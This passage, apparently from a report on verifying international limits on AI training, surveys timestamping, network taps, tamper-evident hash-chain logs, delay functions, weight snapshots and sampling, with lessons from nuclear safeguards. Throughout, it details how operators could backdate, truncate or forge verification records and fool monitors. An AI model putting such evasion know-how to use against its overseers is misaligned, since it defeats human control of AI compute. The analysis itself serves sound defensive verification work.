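- **Timestamp, then sign.** The authority timestamps the content, and the signer includes the token in what it signs. The signature is then younger than the token, as it would be with a beacon value.

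An inspector who mistook the second kind of timestamp for the first would accept a verdict signed on day 88 as one from day 52. Stefan Santesson, who reviewed the specification before publication, feared that developers would miss the difference. He recommended leaving out the second kind, or at least giving it a name such as "payload-only-timestamp". The IETF kept both and labeled them "3161-ctt" and "3161-ttc".

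A time-stamping authority can also lie. If a government can put pressure on the authority, or steal its key, it can obtain tokens with any date. The cryptographers Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta proposed a remedy in 1991, which was to link each timestamp to the one before. In simplified form, the authority computes

link n = hash(link n − 1, document hash n, time n)

To insert a false timestamp for last March, the authority would have to recompute every later link, and customers who hold some of those links would notice. Surety, a company that grew out of this work, also printed a hash of its records in the *New York Times* every week, and nobody can change the copies that libraries hold.

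Linking does not help if all the links stay inside the facility. On day 89 the operator can make its false verdicts and then build a new chain of 900,000 links around them, which takes an ordinary computer about a second. But if a single link appears in a newspaper advertisement on day 52, the operator can no longer change the links before it. The Prover could place the advertisement itself, since the Verifier only needs to buy the paper.

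### Cankaya's system

Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, builds a whole verification system around an outside recipient. He wrote it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US organisation that works on the risks of advanced AI, and presents it as a working draft for others to criticize. The system does not use verdicts signed by a chip. It records the data that enters and leaves a group of AI servers, and works out later what the servers must have been doing. It has seven steps:

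1. Devices called network taps sit on every cable between the servers and the rest of the world, and read all the traffic.
2. Each tap hashes the traffic in fixed portions, without interpreting it. It sends out the hashes but no timestamps.
3. The hashes leave over an optical fibre, after a check that nothing else is hidden in the signal. A splitter in the fibre gives the Prover and the Verifier identical copies.
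4. Each party notes on its own clock when a hash arrives, and stores it.
5. The Prover computes the same hashes from its own copy of the traffic, to make sure that the taps have sent nothing else.
6. The Prover keeps the traffic, or a means of reproducing it, and writes a list of what each stretch of hashes represents.
7. Weeks or months later, the Verifier picks some hashes at random. The Prover takes the matching traffic to a sealed room at the site, where computers repeat the calculation and check it against the rules.

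Leaving out the timestamps in step 2 protects the Prover. Nobody but the tap can check the last few digits of a precise timestamp, so a dishonest tap could use them to smuggle out data. It couldn't do this with a hash, because the Prover can recompute the hash. The Verifier doesn't need the timestamps because it relies on its own clock.

The sealed room contains at least three small groups of computers, one trusted by the Prover, one by the Verifier and one by a third party. A result leaves the room only if the groups agree. If the Prover cannot supply traffic that matches a hash, it fails the check outright. If the repeated calculation gives a different answer, or the three groups disagree, Cankaya calls for an investigation, because a technical fault could be the cause.

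Random sampling keeps the number of checks manageable. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that if 0.1 percent of the records are false, 3,200 samples have a 96 percent chance of including at least one of them, however large the data center is. A training run like DeepSeek's would take up about 13 percent of the chip-days in the running example, so 22 samples would have a 95 percent chance of catching it if every false record fails its check.

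The amount of traffic covered by each hash affects how much storage and computing are needed and how precisely the traffic can be dated. Cankaya and colleagues estimate, on deliberately pessimistic assumptions, that hashing every network packet separately at a site with 100,000 chips could produce 200 petabytes of hashes a year. One hash per month would need almost no storage, but checking it would mean repeating a month of computing, and it would date the traffic only to the month.

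The arrival of a hash proves that the traffic existed by then, but the traffic might be older. An operator could store finished answers inside the servers, send them past the tap on day 52 and use the chips for something else. Cankaya suggests an optional step to make this harder: the servers would also record intermediate values from their calculations, processed with fresh numbers from the Verifier. Those numbers would serve the same purpose as a beacon value.

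Nobody has built the system yet. Cankaya wants to assemble it from parts already on sale, within weeks or months and for less than 10 percent of the cost of the AI hardware. The taps suit sites that run trained models, where a monitored group could be as small as a few hundred chips. About 40 such groups would cover the 10,000 chips in the running example. Training sends much more traffic between chips, so it would need larger groups or faster taps.

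### The dispute over mutually trusted chips

Cankaya designed the system so that neither side has to trust a chip made by the other, and he urges researchers to give much less priority to chips that rival states could both trust. He cites researchers who hid a flaw in a chip by changing only the chemical treatment of its silicon. They added no circuits and left the layout unchanged, so even an electron microscope would be very unlikely to reveal it. He also points to nuclear arms control, where researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides could trust and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. A review he quotes found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities in an electronic system".

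In his system, each side therefore trusts only its own computers. The parts that both must trust contain no electronics that process information. The simplest fibre splitter, for instance, is two glass fibres fused together, which an inspector can examine under a microscope.

Aarne and Petrie are more hopeful about shared chips. They concede that existing commercial designs would probably fall short, and that a designer could plant a subtle weakness, as some suspect the US National Security Agency of having done in two encryption standards. They propose that the participants design the chip together and in the open, justifying every choice to one another. Representatives of each bloc would then watch the factory, and different parties would test the finished chips, which would be allocated at random.

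If the states could not cooperate that closely, Aarne and Petrie suggest putting two guarantee processors in each device, one from each bloc. The device would lock if their outputs differed, so a hidden weakness in one processor would not be enough to falsify a verdict. Both sides would still have to trust the enclosure, so Aarne and Petrie suggest nesting several enclosures from different makers.

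Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, found that no single technique sufficiently protects chip production against tampering. Cankaya and colleagues cite this as a reason to do without shared chips, but Ilhan and colleagues recommend combining several layers of protection, which is closer to what Aarne and Petrie propose. One of those layers, sampling, is weaker than its 63 percent chance of catching 1,000 doctored devices suggests, because that figure assumes that the laboratory recognises any doctored device it examines, and a flaw like the one Cankaya describes might pass.

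For dating alone, Cankaya makes the better case, because the operator can't reach a clock in the Verifier's own country. But his design needs permanent physical monitoring of the site, including who enters, what they touch and whether the servers emit suspicious radio signals. A government that refused to let a hash out over a fibre might also refuse this monitoring.

### A witness device inside the site

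If no data may leave the facility between inspections, the recipient of the hashes has to be inside it. This recipient can be a witness device, a recorder that belongs to the Verifier and stays sealed in the facility. Every evening the site sends it one hash covering the day's verdicts. The device stores the hash with the time on its own clock, and inspectors read the list on day 90.

Cankaya raises a similar possibility, asking whether a stand-in for the Verifier could sit close to the facility or inside it. He also suggests that the taps sign summaries of their hashes so that the Prover cannot drop hashes unnoticed. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* proposes a "verifier interlock", a device through which all traffic from the Prover's computers must pass and which records commitments to it. Unlike an interlock, a witness device receives only what the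 operator sends, so the verdicts also need numbers to show that none is missing.

The Verifier can build the witness device from its own country's chips, avoiding the dispute over shared chips. But the operator has the device to itself for 90 days.

| | Hashes leave by fibre | Witness device inside |
|---|---|---|
| Clock that dates the hashes | In the Verifier's country | In the operator's building |
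| When the Verifier learns that a hash is missing | The same day | At the next inspection |
| What an attacker can falsify after a break-in | Later records only | Possibly every record since the last inspection |

The attacks on a chip's clock work on a witness device too. But a site needs only a few witness devices, so the Verifier can afford to put an atomic clock, several independent oscillators and a large battery in each. The small number also helps the operator, who could break into one device instead of 2,048 chip enclosures. Three devices in separate rooms, at least one of them from a third country, would make a secret break-in harder.

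The device could also sign each day's entry with a new key and erase the old one. Anyone who extracted the key on day 80 could then forge entries from day 80 onwards, but not the entry for day 52. The operator would therefore have to break in before the violation, when it might still be unsure whether it needed to.

A person can also be a witness. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for years. An inspector in a similar post outside an AI facility could receive one slip of paper a day with a 64-character hash on it. The site would have to let the slip out, but its staff could read every character first.

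### Time signals from radio and satellites

A classified site might accept a receiver for radio or satellite time signals more readily than a transmitter, because a receiver only takes signals in. A witness device could use these signals to check its clock. Most civilian time signals are not authenticated, so anyone with a suitable transmitter can imitate them. The European satellite system Galileo has offered authenticated navigation messages since 2025. A satellite sends each message with a code computed from a secret key, and publishes the key a little later. If a receiver gets a message with a valid code before the key is published, nobody else could have produced that code.

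To apply this test, the receiver must already know the time to within about 30 seconds. If the operator has held the receiver's clock back by a day, that day's keys are already public, and the operator can forge messages with valid codes. An ordinary digital signature would prevent forgery but not delay, since the operator could record the signal and play it to the receiver a day later. A genuine message dated noon on day 52 therefore proves only that it is now noon on day 52 or later:

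true time ≥ broadcast time

The operator cannot produce a genuine signal from the future, so a clock that is ahead of the true time will not match any signal. But the operator can delay genuine signals to match a clock that is behind. If the operator stops a clock and then lets it catch up, suitably delayed signals can match it throughout, because it is never ahead. The device might detect that the broadcast seconds are passing too quickly, but only by comparing them with its own oscillator. Sealing the antenna on the roof would not prevent the operator from delaying signals, because they could cover it with a metal box containing a transmitter.

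Authenticated time is more useful after a power failure. When it restarts, a device that has lost the date can at least reject any date earlier than that of the newest genuine signal it has received.

### Delay functions

A verifiable delay function is a calculation that takes a long time to do but little time to check. More computers do not speed it up, because each step needs the result of the one before. The usual example starts with a number x, squares it, keeps the remainder after division by a large number N, and repeats this T times. The result is

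y = x^(2^T) mod N

Nobody knows a shortcut that works without the prime factors of N. The Verifier can make N by multiplying two secret primes, which lets it check the answer quickly. Since 2018, cryptographers have also developed versions with a short proof that anyone can check.

Such a calculation can establish the latest date on which a verdict could have been written, even if nothing leaves the site. The inspectors supply the first x on day 0, and a computer at the site starts squaring. At the end of each day, the facility hashes the current result together with that day's verdicts, and the computer continues from this hash. Getting from the hash of day 1's verdicts to the result on day 90 therefore takes 89 days of squaring. An operator who replaced those verdicts on day 89 would have to redo all that squaring before the inspectors arrived the next day.

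This argument depends on the speed of the operator's hardware. Suppose the Verifier assumes v steps a day and asks for enough steps to fill t days, or v × t. A Prover whose hardware is s times faster does s × v steps a day and finishes in

(v × t) ÷ (s × v) = t ÷ s days

The calculation therefore proves that t ÷ s days have passed, not t. A verdict marked day d must have existed by day 90 − (90 − d) ÷ s.

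| Operator's speed advantage s | Latest signing date for "day 1" | Latest signing date for "day 52" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (none) | Day 1 | Day 52 |
| 1.1 | Day 9 | Day 55 |
| 2 | Day 46 | Day 71 |
| 10 | Day 81 | Day 86 |
| 21 | Day 86 | Day 88 |

The last row comes from a puzzle of repeated squarings that the cryptographer Ronald Rivest set in 1999 and expected to take about 35 years. Bernard Fabrot, a Belgian programmer, solved it in 2019 after running an ordinary processor for three and a half years. A second team, using reprogrammable chips, was on course to finish the same calculation in about two months, roughly 21 times faster.

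The Verifier could narrow the gap by supplying the fastest hardware it can find and setting v to match. A state's secret chip would then probably have a speed advantage much smaller than a factor of 21, but even a factor of 2 leaves room to backfill the first 45 days. Requiring more steps would not help, because an honest site with the standard hardware could not finish them in time. Honest sites also need spare machines running the same calculation, since a computer that fails for a day leaves the chain a day short, just as a day's delay by the operator would.

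## Logs stored in the facility and carried out by inspectors

However the two sides date the verdicts, the operator has to store them until the next inspection if the site releases nothing in between. A store-and-forward log is a record that stays inside the facility until inspectors read it or take it away. Good design can help inspectors notice if the operator deletes or changes the record, but it can't prevent this.

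### A chain of entries

At the end of each day, chip 4,217's guarantee processor adds an entry to its log:

entry n = (verdict n, counter value, clock reading, hash of entry n − 1)

The processor then signs the entry. The entries form a hash chain, as in Haber and Stornetta's linked timestamps, so an operator who alters the entry for day 52 has to recompute every later one.

The counter already reveals missing and repeated verdicts. The hash chain helps if the operator later steals the signing key, because each hash depends on every entry before it. An inspector who makes a surprise visit on day 60 needs to copy only the latest 32-byte hash. If the operator steals the key on day 70 and rewrites the entry for day 52, the rewritten chain will not produce the hash the inspector copied.

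Without that copy, a thief can rebuild and re-sign the whole chain in seconds. *CUSTOS* (2026) describes a log for computer evidence, and its tests have the same limit. The researchers fixed the state of a 10,000-entry log with a hash, called an anchor, after every 1,000 entries. In each of 1,000 trials they altered a field, deleted an entry or replaced a value, then checked whether the next anchor exposed the change. They claim detection only for changes made after an entry is anchored, and only while the signing key is safe. At a site that releases nothing, the last inspection provides the only anchor, so entries made since then lack this protection.

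### Entries for quiet hours

If chips issue verdicts only when they run large jobs, a month without verdicts could mean an idle chip or a disconnected processor. Designers can distinguish the two by adding short "still running" entries to the log, for example one an hour. Each entry contains only the counter value, the time, the previous hash and a note on whether the processor can still read the AI chip's traffic. If the operator cuts the processor's power at 14:00 and restores it at 19:00, the clock readings jump by several hours while the counter rises by one.

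If each chip writes 23 of these entries and one verdict a day, the example site accumulates 21.6 million entries between inspections. At 200 bytes each, they take up 4.3 gigabytes and fit on a memory stick. The counter now has to rise 24 times a day, which rules out fuses.

*Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) notes that trusted hardware can maintain the latest state of a log, but that the surrounding system must ensure that all relevant events reach the log. For example, an operator might move a guarantee processor from a busy AI chip to an idle one. Its "still running" entries would still be genuine, but they would provide no evidence about the busy chip. Only the enclosure that holds the processor and its AI chip together prevents this.

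### One hash for the whole site

Each chain covers only one chip, but the facility can commit to all 900,000 verdicts with a single hash by arranging them in a Merkle tree. transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* explains the method with four records, whose hashes, A, B, D and F, form the bottom row of the tree. Hashing A and B together gives C, and hashing D and F together gives G. Hashing C and G together gives the root, H, which changes if any record changes.

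To prove that the first record is in the tree, the facility gives the inspector the record and two hashes, B and G. The inspector hashes the record to get A, combines A with B to get C, and combines C with G. If the result is H, the record is in the tree. An inclusion proof like this grows by one hash each time the number of records doubles. Since 2^20 is 1,048,576, a proof for one of the 900,000 verdicts needs at most 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. The hourly entries don't need to be in the tree, because each verdict contains the hash of the entry before it and so fixes them too.

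Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, compared a hash chain with their tree on a log of 80 million events. Proving that a randomly chosen event was in the log could take 800 megabytes of data with the hash chain and took 3 kilobytes with the tree.

The hash tree also lets the facility prove that it has only added entries to the end of the log. Suppose the inspectors took home the root on day 0. On day 90 the facility gives them the new root and a small set of hashes from inside the tree, which they use to compute both roots. If the results match the two roots they hold, the new log begins with exactly the old entries. An operator who had returned the log to a state from before day 0 and continued with different entries could not produce this proof.

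The operator could still keep two versions of the log and show them to different inspectors. Crosby and Wallach therefore require auditors to compare the roots they receive, and assume that at least one auditor is incorruptible. They also stress that if a log's owner knows nobody will check an entry, tampering with it will go unnoticed. Trees of this kind are used daily on the internet in Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites. *NovaFabric* (2026), which cites Certificate Transparency, applies such trees to records of AI agents' actions.

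### A log that ends too early

Suppose chip 4,217 breaks the rule on day 80. The operator deletes every entry from day 80 onwards and says that the chip failed that morning. The remaining entries still form an unbroken chain, because each entry refers only to the one before it. *Advanced Cryptographic Techniques for Protecting Log Data*, a thesis on such logs, therefore lists detecting when the end of a log has been cut off among the security requirements.

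If the processor still works, its signed counter value shows how many entries it has made, so the operator's best way to hide a cut in the log is to destroy the processor and its counter. A witness device can still reveal the cut if it received a hash from the processor after day 80.

A closing entry also helps inspectors detect a log that has been cut short. *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1998) describes a design in which the machine finishes each log with a dated final entry and then erases its key, so nobody who breaks in later can write a second, earlier ending. At the example site, each processor could put the inspectors' nonce into its closing entry on day 90 and begin the next log with the hash of that entry. If a log then has no closing entry, either the device failed or someone cut the log, and the inspectors have to examine the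 device to find out which.

### Erasing yesterday's key

The operator who steals chip 4,217's key on day 70 can rewrite day 52 because the processor used the same key on both days. Schneier and Kelsey solve this with a key that changes after every entry:

key n + 1 = hash(key n)

For each log entry, the machine computes an authentication code with the current key, hashes that key to get the next one, and erases the old key. Anyone who has the current key can compute later keys but can't reverse the hash to recover earlier ones. The Verifier knows the starting key, so it can compute every later key and check the whole log.

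Cryptographers call this property forward security. Bellare and Yee (2001), whose work on it also dates back to 1998, studied it more generally in *Forward-Security in Private-Key Cryptography* and applied it to audit logs.

In the original scheme, a Verifier that knows the starting key could forge entries and accuse the Prover of a violation that never happened. *Logcrypt* (Holt and Seamons, 2005) uses public-key cryptography to separate writing a log from checking it. In a treaty device, the processor could generate a new key pair every day, include tomorrow's public key in today's signed entry, and then erase today's private key. Inspectors could then check all 90 days with only the public key from day 0, which would not let them forge entries.

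All of this depends on permanently erasing old keys. If the operator copied the processor's storage on day 51 and restored it on day 70, the old key would come back. Flash memory can also keep an old value when it writes the new one to a different location. The current key therefore has to stay inside the chip, beside the counter, in memory that the processor can reliably overwrite.

Schneier and Kelsey acknowledge that an attacker who controls the machine can make it write anything to the log. Cryptography can reveal that an entry was deleted but can't prevent the deletion. To prevent it, they suggest media that accept only new data, such as a write-once disk or a paper printout. They describe their scheme as a trade-off between how often a machine reports and how often its owner expects a break-in. An air-gapped facility reports every 90 days, so the Verifier has to believe that breaking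 into a processor unnoticed usually takes longer than that.

In their design, the machine and the Verifier also exchange signed messages when a log begins, so the operator can't delete the entire log and claim that none existed. Couriers can carry these messages on disks, and at a treaty site inspectors would do this. The design also lets machines enter one another's latest hashes in their own logs. If the 10,000 processors did this every day, an operator who wanted to change chip 4,217's entry for day 52 would have to change other chips' logs as well.

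### The cost of protecting a log

The main drawback of protecting logs on a busy server is slower performance. Immediately copying each entry to an isolated part of memory can slow some programs by more than half. The usual compromise, described in *HardLog*, is to protect entries in batches, perhaps after tens of seconds, but an attacker can alter them during the wait. *HardLog* proposes a separate audit device, attached to the computer, with a worst-case delay of 15 milliseconds. Even that may be too long, since a simple attack can alter a log in about 5 milliseconds. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) reports that its software system performed 10 to 25 times better than earlier ones under heavy load and lost almost no data.

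A guarantee processor has a much easier task because it logs only 24 entries a day. It can hold back the AI chip's traffic until each entry is safe, and at 15 milliseconds per entry the chip would lose about a third of a second a day. The site's tree also takes little computation. In 2009, Crosby and Wallach processed 1,750 events a second on one processor core. At that rate, all 900,000 verdicts would take about nine minutes.

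*Pirateship* (2026) also gains speed by trusting the hardware. It runs a log on several TEEs and accepts new entries quickly by assuming that no TEE is compromised. A slower procedure, which tolerates compromised machines, audits the entries afterwards. If somebody breaks a TEE, the damage is limited to the unaudited end of the log. At an air-gapped site, the operator owns all the machines, so the inspectors' visit has to serve as the audit, and the unaudited part can cover 90 days.

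### Shavit's weight snapshots

A log of verdicts records only the guarantee processor's conclusions, so if the processor mistook training for something else, nobody can correct the error later. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that chips store raw evidence for inspectors to judge afterwards. Without such records, a visit reveals little about past work. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed et al., 2024) says that inspectors would probably need chips with activity logs to detect unauthorized training.

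The evidence consists of a model's weights, the numbers that change as it learns. A large model is spread over many chips, each with one part in its memory. Shavit's system works as follows:

1. At random moments, the chip's firmware pauses the chip and copies the weights in its memory to the owner's storage.
2. The firmware hashes the copy. A connected chip can send the signed hash to a server that the Verifier trusts. For air-gapped sites, Shavit suggests keeping the hash on the chip, in memory that only the firmware can write to.
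3. The owner keeps a transcript of each training run, with the data, the settings and intermediate copies of the model.
4. Inspectors choose chips at random. They check each serial number, read the stored hashes and look for signs of tampering.
5. The owner loads the matching weights and transcript into a "trusted cluster", a small group of computers that both sides trust and that has no outside connection.
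6. The cluster repeats short stretches of the training to see whether they lead to the recorded weights. It then checks the transcript against the agreed rules.

The snapshots have to be taken at random times because the owner could otherwise load harmless weights just before each one. Shavit suggests an average of one snapshot every ten days. At that rate, the example site would take about 90,000 snapshots between inspections. If each snapshot filled the 80 gigabytes of memory on an H100, the owner would have to store 7.2 petabytes of snapshots and less than 3 megabytes of hashes.

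One chip with an incriminating snapshot is enough to prove a violation, so the number of chips to inspect depends on how many a forbidden run must use. Shavit gives this formula for s, the number of chips to inspect in each period:

s ≥ [log(1 − p) ÷ log(1 − (H ÷ (a × T × C)) × (1 − e^(−f × Tm)))] × (Tm ÷ T)

Here p is the desired chance of detection, H the size of the run in arithmetic operations, a the number of operations a chip can do in a day, C the number of chips the owner has, T the length of the run, Tm the period between inspections and f the snapshot rate per day. H ÷ (a × T) is the smallest number of chips that could finish the run in time T. The factor containing e is the chance that a chip takes at least one snapshot during the period.

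If the rule allows runs of up to H operations, a snapshot from a run's first H operations does not prove a violation. Shavit therefore calculates the chance of catching a run of at least 2H operations. The table gives his results for a 90 percent chance of detection within 30 days.

| Training run | Operations | Days of work for one H100 | Chips to inspect a year if the owner has 100,000 | If the owner has 10 million |
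|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.14 × 10^23 | 3,640 | 24,300 | 2.43 million |
| PaLM | 2.56 × 10^24 | 29,600 | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| Projected model with 280 billion weights | 9.9 × 10^24 | 115,000 | 771 | 77,200 |
| Projected model with 1 trillion weights | 1.27 × 10^26 | 1.47 million | 60 | 6,020 |
| Projected model with 10 trillion weights | 1.3 × 10^28 | 150 million | Too few chips for the run | 58 |

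Wasil and colleagues estimate that training the most powerful models of 2024 took about 10^25 operations, close to the figure in the third row. Shavit estimates that catching a run of that size anywhere in the world would require inspecting 232,000 chips a year, assuming 10 million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as the H100. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, this would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had in 2021. More inspectors would be needed as chips get faster and as developers learn to train equally capable models with fewer operations.

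At the example site, a training run like DeepSeek's takes 114,688 chip-days. Spread over the full 90 days, it would need at least 1,274 of the 10,000 chips. By the formula, checking 17 chips gives a 90 percent chance of detecting the run, and checking 22 gives 95 percent. The site's rule forbids all new training, so any snapshot of training would count as evidence.

This rule also avoids the hardest part of the scheme, which is checking training transcripts, because a site that only runs finished models doesn't need one. Shavit concedes that nobody has a proven test for a false transcript. Hardware noise makes two runs of the same training drift slightly apart, so the test has to accept approximate matches, and researchers have already defeated earlier tests of this kind. An owner could also present one long run as several short ones, which Shavit would counter by requiring every run to start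 from weights that a known random procedure generates. At a site that only runs finished models, each snapshot should match part of a declared model, and the weights should be the same on day 52 as on day 1.

The same chips can also run other work, such as climate models, and Shavit knows of no straightforward way to distinguish such jobs from training, so some chips would need exemptions. The physical checks would also cause problems at a classified site. Shavit suggests removing the sampled chips' storage and then taking the chips to a neutral place, but armed forces may refuse to release any hardware that has handled secret data.

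### What has changed since 2023

Later proposals leave more of the judgement to a guarantee processor. Petrie and Aarne call snapshots relatively straightforward to implement, but object that audits expose sensitive information and could take skilled engineers a lot of time, especially when developers build their models differently. As a compromise, they mention a log that stays in the facility, like an aircraft's "black box", which inspectors read only after an incident. Petrie and colleagues list methods to verify and log a chip's operations among the research still to be done.

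Shavit relies on firmware in the AI chip and acknowledges that a chipmaker could conspire with the Prover to build in a way to turn off the logging. Cankaya avoids that risk by using network taps outside the chip. It also aims to identify every job on the servers, including the use of an approved model for a forbidden purpose.

Baker and colleagues treat on-chip logging as one of six largely independent layers of verification. The others include network taps, power measurements, whistleblowers and staff interviews. They consider the chip layer potentially the most precise, but warn that insecure chips may need replacement. They still list as an open problem how to test for code and data designed to deceive a partial rerun of the work, much the same problem that Shavit left open in 2023.

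### An inspection of the example site

On the morning of day 90, the inspectors issue one fresh nonce for the whole site. Each of the 10,000 processors signs it in a closing entry. The facility arranges the 900,000 verdicts in a tree and hands over the root. The inspectors wait until they have the root before throwing dice to choose which entries to examine. If the operator knew the choice earlier, it could prepare those entries and leave the others false.

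A computer can make the routine checks on every entry. At 10,000 signatures a second, it can check the signatures on the verdicts in 90 seconds while also comparing the counter values, dates and links. Sampling is useful for checks that take much longer, such as comparing a verdict with the processor's detailed measurements or repeating part of a day's work in a trusted cluster.

Suppose the inspectors choose 300 entries. The facility supplies each one with its 20 hashes, so the inclusion proofs come to 192 kilobytes in all. If a fraction q of the entries is false, the chance that a sample of n contains at least one false entry is

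1 − (1 − q)^n

When q is 1 percent and n is 300, this chance is about 95 percent. The table gives the sample size needed for the same chance at other values of q.

| False entries among 900,000 | Rate | Sample for a 95 percent chance |
|---|---|---|
| 114,688 (a run like DeepSeek's) | 13 percent | 22 |
| 9,000 | 1 percent | About 300 |
| 900 | 0.1 percent | About 3,000 |
| 90 | 0.01 percent | About 30,000 |

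These figures assume that every false entry fails the detailed check. If only half of them fail, a sample of 300 entries has a 78 percent chance of revealing at least one false entry when 1 percent of entries are false.

The inspectors also have to draw the entries from the whole site. Suppose all 9,000 false entries come from 100 chips that each produced one every day. If an inspector saved effort by picking three chips and reading all 90 verdicts from each, the sample would have 270 entries, almost as many as before, but only a 3 percent chance of including any of the 100 chips. Inspectors looking for physical tampering have to examine individual chips, so in this case they need a sample of about 300 chips for a 95 percent chance of including one of the 100. Sampling can't reveal anything about chips that are missing from the register.

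Honest errors can cause false alarms. If faults spoil one entry in 1,000, a sample of 300 has a 26 percent chance of including at least one spoiled entry. Cankaya wants both sides to test the system before they rely on it, to learn which false alarms are typical and what causes them.

### Repairs and power cuts

Before a planned shutdown, the processor can write an entry with the reason. A sudden power cut leaves no time for that. When the power returns, the processor's first entry should contain the hash of the last entry before the cut, the new counter value and the time from the battery-powered clock. The difference between that time and the time in the last entry before the cut gives the length of the outage.

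That leaves open whether the AI chip was off as well. O'Gara and colleagues suggest a counter that records the total number of operations a chip has ever performed. If both entries include this total, it should hardly change during a real power cut. A rise equal to three weeks of work would show that the chip was running while nothing was being logged. The counter must be in the AI chip itself and keep counting when the guarantee processor is off.

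If a guarantee processor fails permanently, it can't close its log. The staff should seal the processor in a bag and keep it for the inspectors, who can look for damage and may be able to read the counter. The replacement processor begins a new log with the last hash the site has from the old one. Both sides can record the swap on a paper form with the two serial numbers.

The total length of all outages is a useful check. Even if each of the roughly 485 interruptions expected between inspections removed a whole day's verdict, fewer than 500 verdicts would be missing. To hide a run like DeepSeek's behind invented failures, the operator would need more than 230 times as many. But a small violation could be hidden among genuine failures.

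### Nuclear cameras and seals

Nuclear inspectors have relied for decades on records stored at the host's site. The IAEA, which checks that states don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, installs cameras that take pictures at set intervals, often every few minutes. A modern camera dates, signs and stores each picture inside a tamper-evident housing, and a battery keeps the camera running during power cuts. The pictures also serve as "still running" entries, since a missing picture shows that the camera was off.

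Some of the agency's seals are electronic too. The seal sends light through a loop of optical fibre threaded through the lid of a container or the handles of a door, and records the date and time whenever the loop is opened or closed. Inspectors read these records at their next visit, and some sites also send them to the agency over a network.

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found no known case in which the strongest form of the IAEA's system failed to detect a serious violation. This finding does not cover occasions when a state openly interfered with the equipment. An earlier, weaker form of the system concentrated on declared sites and repeatedly missed secret ones.

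Inspectors have lost access to records stored at a site several times. In December 2002, North Korea removed the International Atomic Energy Agency's seals, disabled its cameras at the Yongbyon nuclear complex and expelled its inspectors. In February 2021, Iran began withholding recordings from some of the agency's cameras, though the cameras kept running. That June, an attack on a centrifuge-parts workshop at Karaj destroyed one of the agency's four cameras there, and the agency never received that camera's stored pictures. In June 2022, Iran removed 27 cameras from several sites. In all these cases, the host could keep or remove the records without forging a signature.

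When a camera fails or a seal breaks, the agency says it has lost "continuity of knowledge". For a container of uranium, inspectors can usually restore it by measuring the contents again. They couldn't do this for the centrifuge parts Iran made while the agency had no recordings, and the agency later reported that it could not restore its knowledge of how those parts were produced. AI computing has the same problem. If a chip trains a forbidden model without a log and the operator then moves the model elsewhere, the chip contains nothing an inspector could measure afterwards.

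## Releasing verdicts without releasing secrets

Inspectors can use dates, counter values and restart records to tell when a chip made its verdicts, but an intelligence service can use the same data to tell when the site was busy, idle or under repair. Heavy use of a military data center might precede an operation, and a week of inactivity might mean that the cooling has failed. The facility's security officers therefore have good reason to withhold some of this data, even if the site has followed every rule.

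### What dates and counters disclose

If chips issue verdicts only when they run a large job, the counter shows how many large jobs ran since the last visit. Restart records are more specific. Forty restarts in one row of racks on the same night suggest a repair, and a restart of the whole site shows when a power failure or planned maintenance occurred. O'Gara and colleagues propose a count of all the operations a chip has performed, which would disclose its workload directly.

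TCG's *Trusted Platform Module Library* (2019), the industry standard for TPMs, also addresses this problem in a section on the privacy aspects of the clock. With some types of signing key, a TPM adds a secret constant to its reset and restart counts before it signs them. This hides the totals, but anyone with two readings signed by the same key can subtract one from the other to learn how many resets came between them.

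Clock readings can also reveal how hard a chip is working. Murdoch's *Hot or Not* studied servers on Tor, a network that hides where a website is located. A busy processor gives off more heat, which changes the rate of the machine's clock, and a distant observer can detect the change in the machine's timestamps. *Hot or Not* suggests that this effect could also carry hidden messages.

At the example site, each guarantee processor might compare its clock with ten others every day and report the differences. A crystal at 65°C in a busy enclosure loses about 42 ppm against one at 45°C in an idle enclosure, by the rule for watch crystals. That is 3.6 seconds a day, which rounding to whole seconds would not hide. Removing the serial numbers would not make the records fully anonymous. Murdoch reports that a clock's rate varies by 1 or 2 ppm on one machine but by up to 50 ppm either way between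 machines, which gives four to six bits about a machine's identity. Six bits would divide the 10,000 chips into 64 groups of about 156.

### Coarser records and their cost

The site can release less detail, but most of the ways to do so also weaken the evidence.

| Remedy | What it hides | What the Verifier loses |
|---|---|---|
| Dates without times | Working hours and short stoppages | Evidence of gaps shorter than a day |
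| One verdict per chip per day, busy or idle | The number of jobs | Nothing, but there is more data to check |
| One combined verdict per site per day | Failures and repairs of individual chips | The chance to check individual chips at home |
| Release after a delay | What the site is doing now | Early warning of a violation |

If the log contains only dated daily verdicts, the operator could disconnect the guarantee processors for ten hours every night and each chip would still produce a verdict every day. Over 90 days, the operator would gain 375,000 unrecorded chip-days, enough for three training runs like DeepSeek's.

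The guarantee processor could prevent this by keeping the exact times to itself and signing only a conclusion, for instance that the day's gaps added up to less than ten minutes. The operator could then hide at most 6,250 chip-days, about 5 percent of such a run. The processor could also report only that its clock agreed with its partners' to within ten minutes. Busy and idle chips would both pass, since their clocks drift apart by about five and a half minutes in 90 days. But the Verifier would have to trust the processor to draw these conclusions correctly, because inspectors would no longer see the times.

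The easiest remedy is to report at a fixed rate, which the example site already does. This hides a chip's workload but not its repairs, because a broken chip stops reporting.

A combined verdict hides repairs too. It might state that at least 9,900 of the 10,000 chips reported that day and that every chip that reported kept the rule. Over 90 days, inspectors would take home 90 verdicts instead of 900,000. But the 100 chips that need not report could do 9,000 chip-days of forbidden work between inspections. Inspectors who wanted to check individual entries would have to do so inside the facility and leave with only the result. Several processors would also have to compute the combined verdict independently, because a single compromised processor could otherwise falsify the record of the whole site.

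### The missile shell game

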